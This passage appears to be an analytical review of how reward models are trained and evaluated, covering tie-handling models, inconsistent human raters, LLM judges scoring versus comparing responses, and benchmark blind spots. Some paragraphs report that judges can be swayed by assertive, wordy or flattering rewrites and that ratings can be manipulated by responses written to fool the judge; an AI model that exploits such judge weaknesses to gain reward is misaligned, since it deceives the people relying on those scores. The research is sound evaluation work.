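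Statisticians have an older model for ties. In 1967, P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper modified the Bradley–Terry formula so that response 1 wins with probability

$$
\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+\lambda e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2-\log\lambda),\qquad \lambda\ge1
$$

This is the learned-threshold model with only three grades and thresholds at $\pm\log\lambda$. Liu and colleagues object that $\lambda$ needs tuning, that more grades would need more parameters, and that a reward model doesn't have to predict ties. Learning the thresholds during training mostly answers the tuning objection, though someone still has to choose the strength of the penalty. Soft labels avoid these parameters only because someone has already decided what probability each grade represents.

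### Raters who contradict themselves

None of these losses can help if a rater has no stable opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such cases in two datasets with ratings on scales of about 100 points. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses. One person saw the same exchange, "Hello" answered by a greeting, three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When the same person rated two wordings of essentially the same request, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

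To measure inconsistency, PluriHarms grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. It then divided the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected for random sets of that person's ratings. A low ratio means the person rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. The abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters, but the body of the paper reports it as the gap between the two groups. If the groups are equal in size, removing one of them moves the overall mean by about half as much, 6.6 points. Filtering also changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The team reached these verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking a majority vote. An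 appendix reports that 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half could be drawn and 11 when only the less consistent half could.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and doesn't simply average out. Their measure makes this conclusion less certain, because prompts on the same theme can differ in severity. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a 95 has a low ratio, while one who rates a request for safety advice differently from a request for instructions has a higher ratio, even if they would repeat every rating exactly. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore come partly from strict raters giving nearly everything a high score. The repeated greetings and reworded prompts are better evidence of inconsistency, although they don't show which ratings to trust.

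Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering or reweighting raters improves a reward model, which they describe as an open question. Their results don't favour comparisons either, since a person with no opinion about two greetings can still choose one. They cite a 1971 finding that people sometimes choose one option but give the other a higher number. When a developer's ratings and comparisons disagree, neither necessarily shows the true preference.

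### Model judges

Recent studies that compare the two formats mostly use language models as judges, because they can judge the same responses in both formats at low cost. The results seem to conflict.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 rate responses from 0 to 100 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The ratings' correlation with reference scores supplied with the data was 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, because much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good responses in general. Best-of-n sampling and the optimal policy under a KL penalty depend only on differences between responses to the same prompt. Selecting the best of four responses using GPT-5's ratings achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have.

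Ties were a major cause. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt received the same score about two-thirds of the time. Landesberg then asked the same model to compare 7,000 pairs directly:

| | Separate ratings | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference when neither is a tie | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

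When two responses had the same rating but different reference scores, the comparison picked the better one 78.5% of the time, so GPT-5 could detect differences that its ratings didn't show. The pairs included 500 very easy ones, which raise the figures in the last row. Landesberg also reports that comparisons didn't always help in stricter tests with four responses per prompt.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found an advantage for ratings. They used four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. They took responses that a judge had ranked second and rewrote them to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge then switched to the rewritten response in about 35% of cases when it compared responses, and in 9% when it rated them from 1 to 7.

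In another test, the team created pairs of responses that followed formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. They told the judges to consider only the instructions. The judges' ratings tied in 85 to 93% of pairs, while their comparisons tied in only 2 to 7%, even though they could declare a tie.

Both studies found that comparisons are sensitive to differences that ratings miss. In Landesberg's data, many of these differences were real, so tied ratings lost information. Tripathi and colleagues had made the pairs equal on the relevant criterion, so a tie was the right answer. Their test therefore favors ratings for being less sensitive, which would be a disadvantage if one response were slightly better. Training on comparisons is still risky, because if a judge reliably prefers the more assertive of two equally good responses, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to its choices will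 assign assertiveness a large reward.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) surveys earlier work and reports that comparisons agree with human judgments better than ratings do, but favour superficial qualities such as length and tone, whether the judge is a person or a model. It also reports that ratings are easier to manipulate with responses written to fool the judge. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated the same response ten times, and at least 20% of the ratings differed from the most frequent one. Preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones scored only slightly lower.

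Researchers also disagree about what counts as an inconsistency. *TrustJudge* (2025) treats a judge as inconsistent if it gives two responses the same score but prefers one when comparing them. By that definition, HelpSteer2's human raters were inconsistent on 45.5% of equally rated pairs. These raters need not have contradicted themselves, because a coarse scale can give the same score to responses that differ slightly in quality. Scoring one response higher but preferring the other is stronger evidence of a problem.

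*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that most inconsistent judgements concern pairs of similar quality, which matter least for ranking. This is consistent with Landesberg's results, in which the accuracy of GPT-5's comparisons rose from 66% for the smallest differences to 94% for the largest. In best-of-n sampling, choosing the worse of two nearly equal responses does little harm. But these inconsistencies matter for estimating distances, because the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models infer distances from them.

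### What the benchmarks leave out

RewardBench and RM-Bench share this limitation. They check only which of two responses gets the higher reward, so any change that preserves the order of the rewards leaves the score unchanged. Wang and colleagues' ratings model typically gives rewards between 0 and 4, like its training data, while their best combined model gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench responses. The two models differ in accuracy by about one point. They will lead to different policies under a KL penalty, whatever $\beta$ a developer chooses, unless one model's rewards are roughly a linear function of the other's, plus a constant that can differ by prompt.

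Even the ranking of the models depends on who supplied the correct answers. Part of RewardBench's hard-chat category treats GPT-4's judgements as the correct answers. Wang and colleagues' best model was within 2.2 points of the strongest competing model on the subsets with human answers, but 11 to 19 points behind it on those with GPT-4's answers. They suggest that the competitor's training data included GPT-4's judgements.

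In one experiment, Liu and colleagues found that a reward model could order pairs accurately but predict probabilities badly. They trained the Gemma reward model on 32,768 pairs, none of them tied. It ordered 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly, but its predicted probabilities had an average loss of 6.48 against the simulated shares, while predicting 50% for every pair would give a loss of only 0.69. The order was nearly right, but many of the reward differences were far too large. When ties made up a quarter of the training pairs, the loss fell to 0.60, while accuracy rose only to 94.7%. Accuracy on RewardBench also rose only slightly, from 83.2% to 84.9%, so it wouldn't have revealed the problem.

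Training a policy tests the size of the rewards more directly, but few experiments besides the translation study have done this with both formats. Wang and colleagues trained policies with DPO versions of the plain, margin and weighted losses. On Arena-Hard, the policies scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, each with a margin of error of about 3 points, so any effect of the grades was too small to detect. Their main reinforcement-learning runs all used the combined reward model, so they don't show which format is better. With that model, the policy scored 58.6 after training with PPO and 85.0 with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm.
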